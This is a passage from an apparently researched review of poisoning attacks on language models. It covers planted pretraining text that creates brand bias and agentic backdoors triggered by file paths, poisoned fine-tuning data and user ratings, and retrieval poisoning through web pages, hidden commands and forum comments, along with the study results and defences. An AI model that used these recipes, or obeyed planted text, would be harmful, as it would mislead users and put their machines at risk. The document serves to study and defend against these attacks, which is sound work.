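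Graf and colleagues tested a wider range of amounts of planted text in 2026, on smaller models. They reused three of the brand pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one brand, planted 40 of them, and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

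Much like Zhang and colleagues, they measured how often a model gave the answer favouring the promoted brand a higher probability than the opposite answer, so a score of 50% means no preference. Before fine-tuning, the clean 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5%, and the same model with 0.1% poisoned training data scored 71.5%.

At a fixed percentage, a larger model sees more planted text because it trains on more text. This allows a comparison with the results of Souly and colleagues. The table gives the number of planted tokens in each model's training data, calculated at 40 training tokens per parameter, and the shift in percentage points before fine-tuning.

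| Model | Planted text at 0.001% | Planted text at 0.01% | Planted text at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 tokens: +3.0 | 260,000 tokens: +9.5 | 2.6 million tokens: +18.6 |
| 150 million | 60,000 tokens: +4.7 | 600,000 tokens: +16.0 | 6 million tokens: +20.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000 tokens: +6.5 | 1.04 million tokens: +15.1 | 10.4 million tokens: +19.6 |
| 709 million | 284,000 tokens: +11.1 | 2.84 million tokens: +17.6 | 28.4 million tokens: +20.7 |
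| 1.3 billion | 520,000 tokens: +11.2 | 5.2 million tokens: +18.7 | 52 million tokens: +19.0 |

The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its percentage of the training data. When the percentage is held at 0.001%, the shift nearly quadruples across the models as the planted text grows from 26,000 to 520,000 tokens. Models that saw similar amounts of planted text also shifted by similar amounts. The smallest model moved by 9.5 points with 260,000 tokens, and the 709-million model moved by 11.1 with 284,000, even though the planted text was ten times more dilute. The match isn't perfect, since 600,000 tokens shifted the 150-million model more than 520,000 shifted the largest. At 0.1% the shift hardly varies with model size, which looks like a ceiling that the models reach at a few million planted tokens.

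In both papers, the amount of planted text predicts the effect on raw pretrained models better than its percentage of the training data does. But the brand preference grows gradually, while the gibberish backdoor's effect jumps somewhere above 100 documents.

Fine-tuning removed most of the shift. Graf and colleagues trained each model further on clean chat and safety examples, and in the 1.3-billion-parameter model at the highest poisoning rate, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. In the largest model, the amount of poison no longer made much difference, as the shift was 2.3 points with 520,000 planted tokens and almost the same with a hundred times as many.

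Shifts this small are hard to tell from noise. The clean fine-tuned models scored between 51.3% and 56.5%, depending on their size, and the paper's tables give no margins of error. These figures also come from planted text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. Graf and colleagues also tried the same kind of text without labels, so that it looked more like something a person might post. That version shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning, but by −0.3 points after.

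These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones. If larger models lose more of the effect in fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues should have found very little left at 7 billion parameters, but they found a consistent bias. Part of the disagreement may be over the word "persistent", which they applied to any measurable effect. They also used different fine-tuning data. Nobody has run the two recipes side by side, so it is unclear whether a brand preference planted in pretraining fades in larger chatbots or only under some kinds of fine-tuning.

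The conditions in both experiments also favored the attacker. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 planted texts. If each text was about 60 tokens long, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on each one about 200 times at the lowest rate and more than 20,000 times at the highest. Deduplication that cuts recurring passages might well remove such copies. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker would need nearly 9,000 comments in the finished corpus, and most comments never reach it.

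The test was also narrow because every question named both brands. A shopper might instead ask "which air purifier should I buy?", and neither team measured how often a model would mention the promoted brand unprompted.

### False medical claims

False health claims are another form of belief manipulation, and here a small shift could do more harm. For a study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The hospital system NYU Langone reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. A US health agency's summary of the study, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), also warns that a small amount of such text can produce models that endanger patients.

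This matches what Graf and colleagues saw in raw models, where 0.001% was enough to move brand preferences. The effort involved depends on the size of the dataset. In a dataset of a billion tokens, 0.001% is 10,000 tokens, which one person could write in a few days, but in a dataset of a trillion it is 10 million.

### Commands that an agent carries out

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reported on a more dangerous goal. Its models were agents, which act on a computer by issuing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker whenever the trigger appeared.

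The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages: imitation of good examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This process is closer to how developers build real agents than the training in the studies of gibberish and brands.

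Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the intended victim's machines, so the attacker would not need to do anything more after planting the text. They also compared mock conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger with documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, like technical documentation.

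The prose worked far better. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agents issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | File-path trigger, prose documents | Rare-string trigger, prose documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With mock conversations, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached only 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct what the model has learned as fact. Models trained without poison never issued the command.

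Allowing thirty-two attempts is generous, although a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command 50.9% of the time when the trigger was the file path and 1.8% when it was the rare string. Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the file path, the rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs.

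The high success rates required about half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250, the finished agents never issued the command at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500 documents the rate was at most 1.4%, and with 50,000 it ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%. The 20.8% rate came from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, not the 4-billion one. Each of these smaller tests was run only once, so the order of the models may be due to chance.

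Hu and colleagues' documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, so Souly and colleagues' 250 documents are more fairly compared with Hu's 2,500, which contained some 500,000 tokens, than with Hu's 250. That much text led a finished agent to issue a malicious command only occasionally, although about the same amount had reliably made raw models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues measured a harder behaviour, after much more training, and either difference could explain the weaker effect.

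Larger agents were easier to poison in Hu and colleagues' study, whereas the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' fine-tuned models were weaker in the larger models. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. That might preserve a rule about a particular file path, which nothing in ordinary fine-tuning would contradict, but not a brand preference, because ordinary fine-tuning contains many questions and answers that resemble the planted ones. This explanation is a guess, and the model sizes in the two studies overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters.

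### Which goals pretraining poisoning has reached

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only whether it produced gibberish, and only before fine-tuning. None of the experiments tested a finished chatbot or agent with more than 7 billion parameters.

| Goal | Largest finished model tested | Result | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 7 billion (Zhang and colleagues) | Worked | 1 million tokens |
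| Leaking private text after a trigger | 7 billion (Zhang and colleagues) | Worked | 100 million tokens |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | 7 billion (Zhang and colleagues) | Failed | 100 million tokens |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | 7 billion (Zhang and colleagues) | Consistent bias | 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons |
| Preferring a brand | 1.3 billion (Graf and colleagues) | Shift of 2 to 3 points, or none without chat labels | 520,000 to 52 million tokens |
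| Running a malicious command after a trigger | 4 billion (Hu and colleagues) | Up to 92.7% in 32 attempts | 100 million tokens |

Bjarnason's guess that a few dozen or a few hundred pages might capture a keyword therefore holds up only for making a raw model break down when its input contains a rare trigger. Giving a model a lasting preference for a product has so far taken far more planted text in pretraining, and the effect was weakest where that text looked most like a real comment.

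Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable to agentic backdoors, but they lacked the resources to test this. For brand preferences, existing results do not settle whether the effect would grow or shrink in larger models.

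## Poisoning through fine-tuning data and user feedback

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference that researchers planted in pretraining. An attacker who can plant examples in the fine-tuning data avoids this, at least until the next round of training. Fine-tuning datasets are also far smaller than pretraining corpora, and their examples show the model directly how to answer.

OpenAI trains its models partly on information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. So a seller of air purifiers might try to influence ChatGPT without putting anything on the web, either by talking to it and rating its answers or by finding work as a trainer.

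### The experiment behind "as few as a hundred"

Bjarnason's claim on softwarecrisis.dev that a hundred entries had been enough came from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* by Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned versions of T5, an open language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training tasks included deciding whether a review was positive and whether a comment was toxic. They planted between 20 and 400 examples containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", which taught the model to treat the phrase as a sign of something positive.

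The researchers then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned James Bond, taken from 13 tasks not used in training. After training on 100 planted examples with wrong labels, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Planted examples with correct labels, which a human checker would have no reason to reject, were less effective. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of them and 77.6% with 400. The attack could also make "James Bond" register as negative or "this talentless actor" as positive. The poisoning did not reduce accuracy on other texts.

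The models trained on ten datasets with about 500 examples each, so the hundred planted examples made up roughly 2% of the total. The experiment could not show whether a hundred would still be enough among a million. It also measured how models classify text, so it did not show that a chatbot would recommend a James Bond film, or an air purifier, to someone who asked for advice.

Bjarnason also repeated the finding that larger models are more vulnerable, but the results were mixed. In the sentiment test, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million one. In a second test, Wan and colleagues tried to spoil the model's output on any task whenever the phrase appeared. The smallest model lost 36.9 points of accuracy in that test, and the largest lost 25.0. Later research tends to support the original claim. Souly and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues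 (2024), who concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning.

All the defences that Wan and colleagues tried reduced the models' ordinary accuracy. The table shows how they affected the attack with 100 wrongly labelled examples, which had an error rate of 92.8% without any defence.

| Defence | Error rate on "James Bond" texts | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the 6.3% of training examples that the model predicted worst | 35.2% | 3.0% |
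| Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Making smaller adjustments to the weights at each step | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Removing the examples the model predicted worst eliminated half the poison, but only because the researchers selected them after two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the planted examples too well for them to stand out, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set. A developer who does not know whether there has been an attack would also have to accept the loss of accuracy in case there was one. Even so, these simple first attempts at a defense stopped most of the errors, so Bjarnason went further than the evidence when he called prevention extremely difficult, "if not realistically impossible".

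### More clean data gives little protection

Wan and colleagues had left open whether a larger fine-tuning dataset would dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Meta's open chatbot model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They planted a backdoor that made the models answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Safety training had removed a backdoor of this kind in the earlier pretraining experiments, but this time the planted examples were in the safety training data.

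For Llama, the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of planted examples, as it had in pretraining. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the same pattern, both for harmful requests and for a backdoor that switched the model's language.

The poisoned Llama models otherwise behaved normally. They still refused harmful requests without the trigger or with a similar-looking phrase, and they did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data. The researchers repeated each Llama experiment five times and reported the median. Their conclusion applies to planted examples scattered at random through the data, and they measured the backdoor straight after fine-tuning, without training the models further.

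They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service for developers, so they changed only their own copy of the model. The experiment is therefore closer to a shop's fine-tuning of a support chatbot on customer messages than to an attack on ChatGPT. Bjarnason had worried about this case too, because fine-tuning on user data seemed to be a common way for businesses to adapt language models. A business with 100,000 clean examples could not assume that they would cancel out the effect of a few hundred bad ones.

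### What an ordinary user's ratings can do

Chatbot users cannot normally write training examples, because the model writes the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could get around this using only prompts and ratings. They simulated a user who got the model to produce false statements and then upvoted them. In the main experiments, they mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 examples from a public dataset and used the mixture to train Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model.

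In multiple-choice tests, the attack raised the share of answers that accepted an invented animal as real from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. Here too, the number of planted ratings mattered more than their proportion, as 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary examples still produced a rate of 73%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

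But people seldom offer a chatbot two answers to choose from. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model answered from its earlier training, even after training on 5,000 ratings of which 2,000 were planted. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 ratings were planted, 16% of its answers contained planted claims, though it is hard to imagine an attacker supplying half of a company's feedback.

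The exception was computer code, where only 200 planted ratings led the model to write a particular security flaw into 60% of its solutions to open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows. If so, promoting a well-known purifier brand might be easier than promoting an invented one, but they did not test brand preferences.

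The training method also seems to matter. Most of these results come from KTO, which learns from single ratings such as a thumbs up. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers report an effect of 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open questions. They call this comparable, but it is far weaker than with KTO.

An attacker has much more influence if they can write the training examples, which is closer to a dishonest contractor's position than a user's. When Hillel and colleagues put false statements directly into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples, the model repeated them in 93% of its answers to open questions.

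In most other studies of preference data (the comparisons and ratings used to train a model to give answers people like), the attacker has this kind of access. *SAFER* (2025) summarises two of these studies. In one, planting as little as 0.5% of the preference data created a harmful backdoor. In the other, attackers manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the preferences. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a dishonest annotator reverses some preferences so that the model learns to write longer answers.

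Theory gives some reason to doubt that such small amounts are always enough. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), Nika and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need a large number of them. This result does not cover reversing existing preferences, which removes an honest signal as well as adding a false one, but requires access that a chatbot user does not have.

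### Whose conversations the companies use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Anthropic was the last of the three to do so. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out that took effect on 25 September 2025, in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

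The table compares the rules in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) with Google's rules. Google's are taken from the anoni.net community's summary of Google's help pages, *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), and the summary's longer Chinese version, *Gemini 個人帳戶對話用於模型訓練的範圍與關閉方式* (2026).

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
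|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | Opt-out for Free, Pro and Max | On by default for adults |
| Chats excluded from training | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
| Rated answers | May use the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | May use the feedback, and stores the whole conversation for up to five years | May use the rating and the previous 24 hours of chat, even with the setting off |
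| Business accounts | Off by default | Separate commercial terms | Off without the customer's permission, in eligible editions |

Until recently, Gemini users who wanted to keep their chat history had to let Google train on it. On 17 November, McNeal (2026) reported in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that Google would separate the two settings in the coming weeks.

These opt-outs protect users' privacy but do not stop attackers, who want the company to use their conversations and will leave the setting on. The exception for ratings matters more, because it means all three companies may train on the kind of feedback that Hillel and colleagues studied.

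The companies describe little vetting. When OpenAI describes how it prepares conversations for training, it mentions only steps to reduce the amount of personal information in them. The spam filters it describes elsewhere apply to web content. Google sends some chats to human reviewers, who judge whether answers are poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. A reviewer might well catch a false statement that a user had rated up, but Google does not publish what share of chats reviewers see.

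Anthropic separates ratings from the user's ID before using them. This protects privacy but could make it harder to notice when hundreds of ratings come from the same person, unless Anthropic looks for such patterns beforehand. Any of the companies may have checks they don't disclose, since a detailed description would help people get around them.

### How far an anonymous user could get

Submitting a conversation to ChatGPT is easy because it does not require an account. Signed-out users have to turn off training separately in each browser. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* refers signed-out Gemini users to the company's general privacy policy.

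Much less is known about how companies then use the conversations. A company may select only a tiny fraction of them for training. It may keep a user's question but have a trainer or another model write a new answer, in which case rating up a false answer would achieve nothing. Or it may use ratings only in aggregate, to see which version of a model people prefer. Nobody outside the companies can estimate the odds that a conversation will end up in training data, as researchers could for comments on web pages.

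The number of ratings an attacker must submit depends on what share of rated conversations the company trains on. In a hypothetical case where the attacker needs 100 planted ratings in the training data and the company trains on one rated conversation in a thousand, the attacker would have to submit about 100,000. One person could not do that by hand, and a script running on a few accounts would be easy to spot. Someone who controlled thousands of accounts would have a better chance. If the company used one in ten, the attacker would need only about 1,000 ratings, which a patient person could submit in a few weeks.

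User feedback influences commercial models, at least in bulk. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, or excessive flattery, in GPT-4o as an example of the risks of learning from such feedback. That problem did not require an attacker, and it concerned the model's general manner. To change the model's answers about one purifier, an attacker would need to get enough planted ratings about that purifier through selection.

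Contractors are in a stronger position because they may write the model's example answers themselves. Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate a contractor's workforce, but that the feasibility of poisoning at this stage is "less well studied". An infiltrator would need to get hired, work on the right subject, and get past any checks the company makes on its contractors' work.

Attackers can also submit poisoned examples to public datasets, without working on the model or having a chatbot account. Wan and colleagues note that the academic project behind Super-NaturalInstructions, the dataset they used in their experiments, encouraged anyone to submit examples. A developer who fine-tunes a model on such a dataset relies on its maintainers' checks, and a poisoned example that the maintainers accept can reach every model fine-tuned on the dataset.

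## How planted web pages change answers while the chatbot searches

A seller who can't get praise for an air purifier into a model's training data can still publish it on the web, where a chatbot may find it. Retrieval poisoning only requires the planted text to be among the few pages or extracts that the chatbot reads before it answers, which can happen within a day. But a search engine chooses from far more pages than a chatbot can read, so most planted pages will have no effect.

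### From question to answer

ChatGPT may answer a question about which air purifier to buy from its weights alone, in which case a newly planted page can't affect the answer. If it does search, OpenAI says its queries may draw on the user's approximate location and saved memories. For example, when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan ones. A seller therefore can't be sure which words a page will have to match.

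The search engine returns a ranked list of results. Some systems give the model only snippets, the few lines of text that appear under each link, while others fetch whole pages. Some systems also use a second program to re-sort the results and keep only the best. The software limits the number of words, so it may cut off the ends of long pages. The model reads what remains, writes an answer that may use some of it, and adds citations.

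A planted page can drop out at any of these steps. For *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues built a test search engine with 171,003 real web documents, so that they could follow a page through the whole process. They write the process as

answer = G(q, F(q, R(q, D)))

The retriever, R, searches the collection D for documents that might help answer the question q. The reranker, F, ranks them, and the generator, G, writes an answer from the top-ranked ones.

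The team took pages already ranked in the top ten and had a language model rewrite their main text, using ten methods from earlier research on GEO. Then they asked the same questions again. On average, 16% of the pages fell out of the top ten, and the share cited in the answers fell from 50% to 47%. Across the experiments, 5.8% of the pages dropped just one place, from tenth to eleventh, so the generator never received them.

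A seller who plants a page for one particular question has an easier task than the rewriting model, which did not know which question would follow. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also designed a method that took all three stages into account, and it raised the citation rate to 58%. They edited ordinary web pages, so the experiment measured how hard it is to stay in the results, not whether a model would repeat a false claim.

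A page that reaches one chatbot may miss another. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared the sources used by Google's ordinary search, its Gemini chatbot and its AI Overviews. Gemini and AI Overviews had the least similar lists of any pair.

### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested retrieval poisoning by publishing false claims about himself. He described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Lily Ray, a search-optimisation expert, had told him that a single article on a person's own website could change chatbots' answers. So he wrote an article ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put it on his personal site, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. The other reporters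 on the list were either made up or real people who had agreed to take part.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the Gemini app and AI Overviews reproduced Germain's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was better at filtering out such pages or just slower to pick this one up, so the result doesn't establish that Claude resists this kind of manipulation.

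Germain had chosen a subject with no competition. According to Gizmodo, Google's search data showed a flat line for hot-dog-eating journalists, so one page could easily dominate the results. A page about air purifiers would have to compete with thousands of others. Germain expects chatbots to do well on common knowledge, where many sources agree, and worse on narrower questions such as product recommendations.

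Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that put her first, but the chatbot still named him. He could not remember later whether the chatbot was Google's or OpenAI's. He thinks it named him because his claim had by then appeared in several places, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. If his guess is right, debunking a planted claim can make a chatbot more likely to repeat it, at least for a while.

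The coverage may also have helped to correct the answers. When Gizmodo tried the question, Google's overview replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT offered a list of hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo pressed it for real information, it called Germain's title fake and linked to his original page and several follow-ups.

Germain's test was a demonstration and gives no success rate. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a more systematic live test, using ten invented topics ranging from food to places. The researchers published three posts about each topic on public platforms. They then asked ten AI search services three questions per topic every day for a week, which produced 2,100 answers.

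For nine of the ten topics, answers cited a planted post or repeated one of its made-up details. The exception was an "aroma storage box", apparently because the services misread or rewrote the name and so found other pages. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts most widely, while DeepSeek cited none of them.

These topics had as little competition as Germain's, so the nine-out-of-ten result is a poor guide to what would happen with a product that other people have already reviewed.

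### Attacks on pages the model had already found

Earlier laboratory research mostly examined how a model responds once it has received the planted text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) explain that for an attack to succeed, the retriever has to select the planted text for the question, and the text has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. In one test, they added five texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, even though the simulated attacker could not see the database or query the retriever or the model.

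Five planted texts among 2.7 million can change an answer because the model reads only the few texts that the retriever selects, and the planted ones may be most of those. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the attack works only when the planted texts retrieved outnumber the retrieved texts with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could add texts to the database. That is reasonable for the open web, where anyone can publish, but a page there also has to outrank its competitors.

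In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked commercial products, including Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They put up pages for fictitious cameras, some with hidden commands to the model, and asked Copilot for a recommendation. It recommended the camera whose page had the hidden command 2.5 times as often as a comparable rival. Without the attack, Copilot always recommended both, so the attack worked by removing the rival from the answer.

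When the fictitious cameras competed with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, hidden commands also raised the fake products' recommendation rate, from 34.0% to 59.4%, about the same as the real cameras' 57.9%. Commands were the most effective technique on search engines, but some pages succeeded by promoting their product without giving any instruction.

In tests with four competing products, each seller did better by using the attack, whatever the others did, but they all did worse when several used it at once. The more sellers attacked, the less often the chatbots recommended any product. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything.

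These results depended on the chatbots reading the pages. The test pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find them, so Nestaas and colleagues told the chatbots to look on the researchers' own website. They concede that real users are unlikely to ask that way, and say that a complete attack would also require traditional search engine optimization.

They ran one test without this help. Their laboratory's GitHub page already ranked near the top for questions about the laboratory, and they added a footnote to it saying that no other source about the laboratory was reliable. Bing Copilot and Perplexity both followed the footnote, and often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, even though it was the highest-ranked result. The planted text had changed answers through an ordinary search, although the subject had few competing pages.

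The figures are for the products as they were in early 2024. The researchers reported the problem to the companies that March, and Microsoft said it was building further protections.

### Forum comments and research agents

A seller who has no high-ranking page can add a comment to someone else's. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how often such a comment would reach the model, and how often the model would then repeat it, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Their work largely answers the objection that these studies assume the model will retrieve the planted text.

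Deep-research agents are programs that break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. The researchers tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions in 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and investments. Many of the questions were rephrasings of one another. The same forum threads and videos kept coming up, even though an agent runs dozens of searches. For each agent, in at least 10 of the 11 topics, at least one page of user-generated content appeared for two or more questions.

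To simulate an attack, the researchers placed their own software between the agent and the search engine. Whenever a chosen page came up in the results, the software added about 13 words to that page's snippet, promoting an invented product or business. This did not change the live web, so no real user could come across the text.

The table shows the results when the researchers altered the snippet of a single page for each topic.

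| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-generated pages among all pages retrieved | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Search returned the altered snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented entity, when the search returned the snippet | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the invented entity, out of all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The study's best-known figure, 38–51%, comes from the third row. It is a conditional rate, which leaves out every run in which the altered snippet never reached the agent. No report named the invented entity in those runs, so the overall rate is simply a product:

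P(named) = P(returned) × P(named, given returned)

For Co-STORM this is 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 30.7%. The overall range of 22–37% better measures how often the simulated attack worked. The detailed results show that the 38–51% figures count mentions, although the paper's abstract describes them as citations. Citations were more common than mentions. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it, but named the invented entity in only about half of those reports.

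A seller who gets a mention may also still miss the top recommendation. In one of the paper's examples, an invented restaurant appears with praise alongside several real ones, but not in first place.

Thirteen extra words make up a large part of a short snippet, so the researchers also gave the agents complete Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words in each of three threads per topic. The planted text was then at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. When the planted text reached the agents, Co-STORM named the invented entity in 52.5% of its reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%.

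Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov compare these rates with those for one altered snippet and conclude that the extra text weakens the attack only modestly. The test with three altered snippets, where the rates were 61.9%, 52.4% and 41.7%, is a closer match. By that comparison, an agent that read the whole thread was still easy to fool, but the attack's success rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower, even though the planted text was ten times as long.

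Results also varied widely by subject. When the altered snippet reached them, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the models are more likely to treat an unknown currency as dubious. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the chosen page never came up. In a later test of Co-STORM with a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements, the search returned planted text for 99 of them, and 46 reports (10%) named a compound that does not exist, a rate well below the main results.

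The experiment favoured the attack in some ways. The researchers chose topics where people value advice from forums and where manipulation could be profitable, and they could see the agents' searches, which an outsider cannot. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current one might be harder to manipulate. The researchers didn't test how long a planted comment would last before a moderator removed it. They tested several defences, but none stopped the attack without making the reports worse in some way.

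### How far this applies to ChatGPT

The Cornell Tech team could not test the full attack on commercial systems. OpenAI and Google run the searches on their own servers, where outsiders cannot alter the results, and the researchers considered it unethical to post planted text on the live web. They could only ask each company's research agent the 176 questions and count the citations.

Of the 5,157 pages that Gemini Deep Research cited, 12.1% were user-generated, compared with three of the 748 pages (0.4%) that OpenAI Deep Research cited. The OpenAI agent may rarely retrieve forum pages, or it may read them without citing them, and its reports do not show which. If it rarely retrieves them, planted comments would have had little chance of reaching it.

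This result concerns one OpenAI research agent, and ordinary ChatGPT searches may draw on other sources. The Cornell Tech paper refers to an industry analysis that found Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. But *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study based on 651 queries, found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own websites. Gemini took 83% of its citations from third-party sites, including 13% from Reddit. If that pattern holds for household goods, a purifier maker's own website would matter more for ChatGPT, and third-party forums would matter more for Gemini.

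### Citations, corrections and deleted pages

Retrieval poisoning is usually easier to notice than training poisoning because the answer may link to the planted page. A reader who followed the link to Germain's site would have seen that Germain, a journalist, had declared himself a champion.

But chatbots often don't link to their sources. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.6% of Gemini's and 95.8% of Perplexity's had no citations. Some of those answers may have come from the model's weights without a search, so a missing citation does not always mean that the chatbot used a web page without citing it. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT's citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

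A chatbot may not cite the page that manipulated its answer. Nestaas and colleagues hid commands on one page to promote another page, for an invented newspaper. This worked on Bing at most 25% of the time, compared with 95–100% when the commands were on the promoted page. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing did not mention the page that contained the commands, so readers could not have found them by checking its links.

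Deleting a planted page should end its effect on searches, but this may take time because search engines use a stored index that lags behind the web. The claim may also have spread to other pages by then.

A researcher named Osmanovic Thunström posted fake papers about an invented eye disease, "bixonimania," to see whether chatbots would accept it as real. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition by April 2024. Futurism reports that Gemini and Perplexity accepted it too, although the papers referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*.

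The preprint server has since removed both papers, but bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page. In 2026 ChatGPT described the condition to the journal *Nature* as probably made up, and a few days later described it as real. A chatbot could have found the name through a search or in its training data, and deleting the papers would not remove it from a model that had already learned it.

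## Why search manipulators have a reason to target chatbots

Germain and Osmanovic Thunström planted false claims to see whether chatbots would repeat them. Other people manipulate search results for a living, and they can now use the same skills on chatbots.

### Thirty years of search spam

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so site owners repeated popular search terms many times (keyword stuffing) or hid them in text the same colour as the background. By 1996 the practice was common enough to have a name, spamdexing. Google also ranked pages by the links pointing to them, so spammers built link farms, networks of sites that exist mainly to link to one another. They also posted links in blog comments and bought expired domains to inherit the links that earlier owners had earned.

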